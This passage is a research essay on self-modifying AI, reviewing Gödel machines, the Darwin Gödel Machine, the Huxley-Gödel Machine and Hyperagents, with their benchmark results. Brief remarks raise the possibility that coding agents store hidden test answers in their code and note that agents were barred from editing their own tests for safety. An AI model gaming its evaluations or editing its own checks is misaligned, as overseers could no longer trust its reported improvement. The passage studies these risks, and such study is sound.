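C(A) is the set of yes-or-no problems D for which D ≤_T A, meaning that some program with access to A, a source of answers, always solves D. Lu proves that a system that revises itself by computation, with no help beyond A, can solve only the problems in C(A), even if it also revises the procedure that makes the revisions. To solve any other problem, it would need a new source of answers.

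In principle, then, a flexible reasoner does not need self-modification, which could change only how fast it reasons and how efficiently it learns. C(A) sets no limit on time or memory, and Lu explicitly does not treat it as a ceiling on practical improvement.

The line between a program and its data depends partly on how the system is described. A laptop's processor stays the same when its owner installs new software, although the laptop can then do different things. If a system writes and runs its own software, two people might agree about everything it does while one calls it a fixed machine with new data and the other calls it self-modifying.

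### What a fixed search costs

The opposing argument is that a system with limited time may be unable to find solutions it could easily run. Suppose a learner has ten basic operations and solves problems by trying every sequence of them. A problem that takes 12 steps has 10¹² possible sequences, so at a million a second, the search could take more than 11 days. Now suppose the learner has gained three new operations from experience, each equivalent to a sequence of four old ones, and the solution consists of these three. With 13 operations, there are 2,197 sequences of three steps, which take about two milliseconds to try.

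The learner could have found the answer before, but not in time to use it. This supports Serov's objection to fixed symbols, since a learner's basic vocabulary can determine which problems it solves in practice. But a fixed search procedure could improve just as much if it could add operations to its list, so the learner in this example needs lasting skills but not self-modification.

Sometimes the search procedure is the obstacle. If a program misses lessons from other domains because it ranks documents by similarity, storing more lessons will not help, so someone has to change the ranking method.

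A similar problem affects general problem-solvers that are optimal in theory. For some designs, running time provably grows no faster than that of the best possible program, apart from a constant factor. But if that factor is a trillion, a task the best program finishes in one second takes about 32,000 years. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* argues that a machine able to rewrite its own search could remove such delays if it could prove that the change was useful.

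Both arguments can be right, because one concerns what a system can compute and the other concerns what it can find in time. A fixed interpreter limits a system little if everything important runs on top of it, but a fixed search can keep the system from solving a solvable problem in time. Even then, the system doesn't have to modify itself. People built a better harness for GPT-6 Astra that raised its best score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points without changing its weights. Self-modification becomes important when no programmer is available or nobody knows what to change.

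### Waiting for a proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that could safely rewrite any part of itself. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how a formal statement can refer to itself. *Gödel Machines* explains that the machine rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

Schmidhuber's overview of the field, *2006* (2007), describes the parts of a Gödel machine. Its original software contains axioms describing the hardware, the software itself and whatever is known about the environment. It also contains a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and a proof searcher, which systematically generates pairs of a possible proof and a new program. When the searcher finds a valid proof that switching to the new program would raise expected utility, the machine switches.

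The condition is roughly

E[utility | switch now] > E[utility | keep searching]

The right-hand side includes any better rewrite the machine might find later, so a proof of this inequality shows that waiting for an alternative isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal. The machine may even delete its proof searcher if it can prove it would do better without one.

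Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. In their example, a new testing tool that might seem certain to help a coding agent could confuse it if its language model had learned to work differently. A proof that the tool helps would have to show how billions of weights respond to it on tasks that nobody has set yet.

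Lu's results show a more general obstacle. No method can take any two programs that always give an answer and produce a finite list of questions certain to reveal whether they differ. Some changes can still be proved to be improvements, such as replacing a sorting routine with a faster equivalent. But a machine that requires proof would have to pass up many real improvements that it cannot prove.

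*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* claims that if no provably useful, globally optimal rewrite exists, people will not find one either. That may be true, but programmers seldom look for such a rewrite. They make a change that seems sensible, test it, and keep it if the results improve.

Tests provide a weaker guarantee. In an example from Lu, each input has three features that can be on or off, and the answer is "yes" if an odd number of certain features are on. One rule counts the first and second features, while another counts only the third. The rules disagree when only the first feature is on, but they agree on all three inputs with exactly two features on, so an agent tested only on those three inputs could pass with the wrong rule. Three better-chosen tests would identify the right rule, but choosing them requires knowing the form of the rule in advance.

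### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced proof with testing. Their system improves coding agents, each consisting of a language model and a scaffold written in Python. It starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then repeats these steps:

1. Sample an agent from the archive, which contains the first agent and its surviving descendants.
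2. Show a separate language model a record of a task that this agent failed, and ask it to propose one general improvement.
3. Have the agent make that improvement in its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

An agent with score α and n working children has a chance of selection proportional to

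w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents with few children. For example, an agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the weaker agent is nearly three times as likely to be chosen next. This lets the search return to an idea that looked poor at first. The best agent's ancestry included two changes that temporarily lowered the score.

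After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and begun to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. Here the Polyglot scores come from a subset of 50 tasks:

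| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always extend the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so always extend the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, there was almost no progress, because one bad edit spoiled everything after it. When the first agent made every edit, and so the editing agent never got better at the task, the system still improved by 19 points on SWE-bench Verified, nearly two-thirds of the full gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the scaffold, and letting improved agents make the changes added up to 11 points.

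The runs in that comparison had unequal costs. A full run on SWE-bench Verified took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, while a run that used only the first agent as editor or had no archive cost $10,000. Spending more on the cheaper runs might have narrowed the gap, though Zhang and colleagues report that progress soon slowed when the first agent made every edit. They also found that 51.3% of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when only the first agent made edits, which suggests that some agents had become better editors.

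Choosing the best of many agents also inflates scores. If 40 agents each had a true success rate of 20%, the top scorer on a 60-task test would be expected to get about 31%. Luck is unlikely to produce a score of 50%, especially since the system tested its leading agents on 200 tasks, but it makes small differences between methods unreliable.

OpenAI, which published SWE-bench Verified in 2024, announced in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Its audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. The first and last agents took the same tests with the same language model, so these faults alone don't explain the rise from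 20% to 50%, but they make it harder to know how much coding ability the final score represents.

The system also showed the hidden tests for the failed task to the model that proposed improvements, so an agent could have stored answers in its code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this. The best agent developed on SWE-bench Verified also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, although it had never trained on that benchmark.

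Other transfers were less consistently successful. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench Verified, only 4.5 points above the starting agent. When the language model was changed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, however, the gain over the starting agent with that model was only 1.2 points. All of these tests involve programming, so they show transfer within coding, not between distant subjects.

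### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that a good coder is also a good starting point for further improvement. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found this to be only weakly true. They compared the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection measure with the best score each agent's descendants eventually achieved. The correlation was 0.29 on a set of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot.

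Their alternative is to judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants:

estimate = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

Suppose one agent passes five of ten tests and its descendants pass eight of 40. Pooling these results gives an estimate of 13/50, or 26%. Another agent passes three of ten and its descendants pass 24 of 40, for an estimate of 27/50, or 54%. The system will usually extend the second agent, even though its own score is lower. The system also adds some randomness to the choice so that it tries agents with few results so far.

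This estimate correlated with the later success of descendants at 0.78 and 0.63. To avoid circular results, the researchers calculated it without the branch that contained the best descendant.

The resulting system solved 34 of the 60 tasks (56.7%), compared with 32 (53.3%) for the Darwin Gödel Machine under the same conditions. This difference is too small to show that its final agent was better. The saving in computing time is more convincing. The system took 517 processor-hours, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, although some of the saving came from running tests and edits in parallel rather than from choosing agents better.

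A larger run used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The final agent then scored 40.1% on unseen tasks from a related benchmark. The original agent scored 34.8%, and a leading agent designed by people scored 39.6% with the same language model.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew the true potential of every clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, under some strong assumptions. They assume that proofs use no resources, every edit uses the same amount, only the final agent's performance matters, and the system can repeat any trial under the same conditions. Schmidhuber's original machine runs only once, and searching uses up some of its time. The man at the sink also can't pour the vinegar, observe the result and start again.

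### Editing the editor

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that proposes improvements, and no agent could change it. This works tolerably well for programming because an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at editing its own code. Getting better at writing poetry might not help an agent edit its code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that performs tasks and another that edits the program, including the editing part. The researchers began with a very simple version of each part and kept the archive from the Darwin Gödel Machine.

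The researchers ran the system for 100 rounds on two tasks together. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it wrote the reward function that a simulated four-legged robot would learn from. They repeated each experiment five times and reported the median.

| System | Predicting acceptance | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
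| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed editor | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The zeros for predicting acceptance are misleading because the starting agent's answers were in the wrong format. A coin toss would be right half the time. Some of the apparent improvement therefore came from learning how to submit an answer. An agent people designed for the task scored 0.630, so 0.710 is a respectable result but a much smaller advance than the table suggests. The lead over the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant for either task, so the system roughly matched what people could achieve by adapting the editor by hand.

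The researchers then tested whether a better editor helped in a new domain. They took hyperagents from those runs and gave them 50 rounds to produce an agent that could grade solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. They kept the editor fixed during these rounds so that they measured only what it had learned in the earlier runs.

| What came from the earlier tasks | Gain in grading accuracy |
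|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| The task-performing part | 0.100 |
| The editing part | 0.620 |
| Both parts | 0.630 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the editing part, which had learned to record which changes raised or lowered scores and to keep notes on why. In one note, it recorded that one version of the paper reviewer was the most accurate but too harsh, and planned to combine it with a more balanced version. The editors from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced no gain on the same test.

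This is the best evidence here that a system can learn how to improve in one subject and use that ability in another. But the starting agent for mathematics also scored zero because of its output format, so part of the gain again came from fixing the format. In a longer comparison, the editor could keep changing for 200 rounds. Systems with the earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier experience seems to have given the system a head start without clearly raising the level it could eventually reach.

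The useful edits added persistent notes and a record of past results, which a designer could have included from the start, as designers of cognitive architectures do. Self-modification in this experiment revealed that the system needed a memory. This does not show that a system with a good memory must also be able to rewrite itself.

### Fixed weights and outside tests

None of the three systems changes the language model's weights. Wang and colleagues treat them as fixed hardware, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave retraining for future work. An agent can therefore improve how it searches, checks and records things, but it can't repair how the model stores a fact. It can make the model write out a step that latent reasoning misses, without fixing the failure inside the network.

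Scores from different systems also can't show which method of self-modification is best, because the systems use different language models. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a later system that scored 78.3% on the same 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks on which the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7%. The later system used a newer model, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the search.

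People also decide what counts as an improvement. Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues recount that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules. Much of this evaluation now relies on benchmarks. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system that evolves a reviewer together with the coding agent, but the reviewer only provides an extra signal before the full benchmark test.

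In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, the agents could not change the tests or the rule for selecting parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed partly for safety, and state that their results do not establish self-accelerating or unlimited improvement. An outside test keeps a system from rating itself as improved without evidence, but it also determines what the system learns to prioritize. If a benchmark contained a thousand household questions and only one about mixing chemicals, an edit that made the agent faster at the others could raise its score even if the agent could no longer recognize which mixtures release chlorine gas.

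These experiments measure whether agents get better at programming, reviewing, designing rewards or grading, and whether a way of improving carries over. None of them tests the ability described in the original claim, because an agent could do well at all of these tasks without noticing that a fact from chemistry applies to cooking. A direct test would let a system edit itself while it worked on one set of subjects, then give it new facts from two other subjects and a task that depends on connecting them but doesn't mention the connection. The test would compare that system with one that had the same weights, memory and computing budget but could not edit its program.
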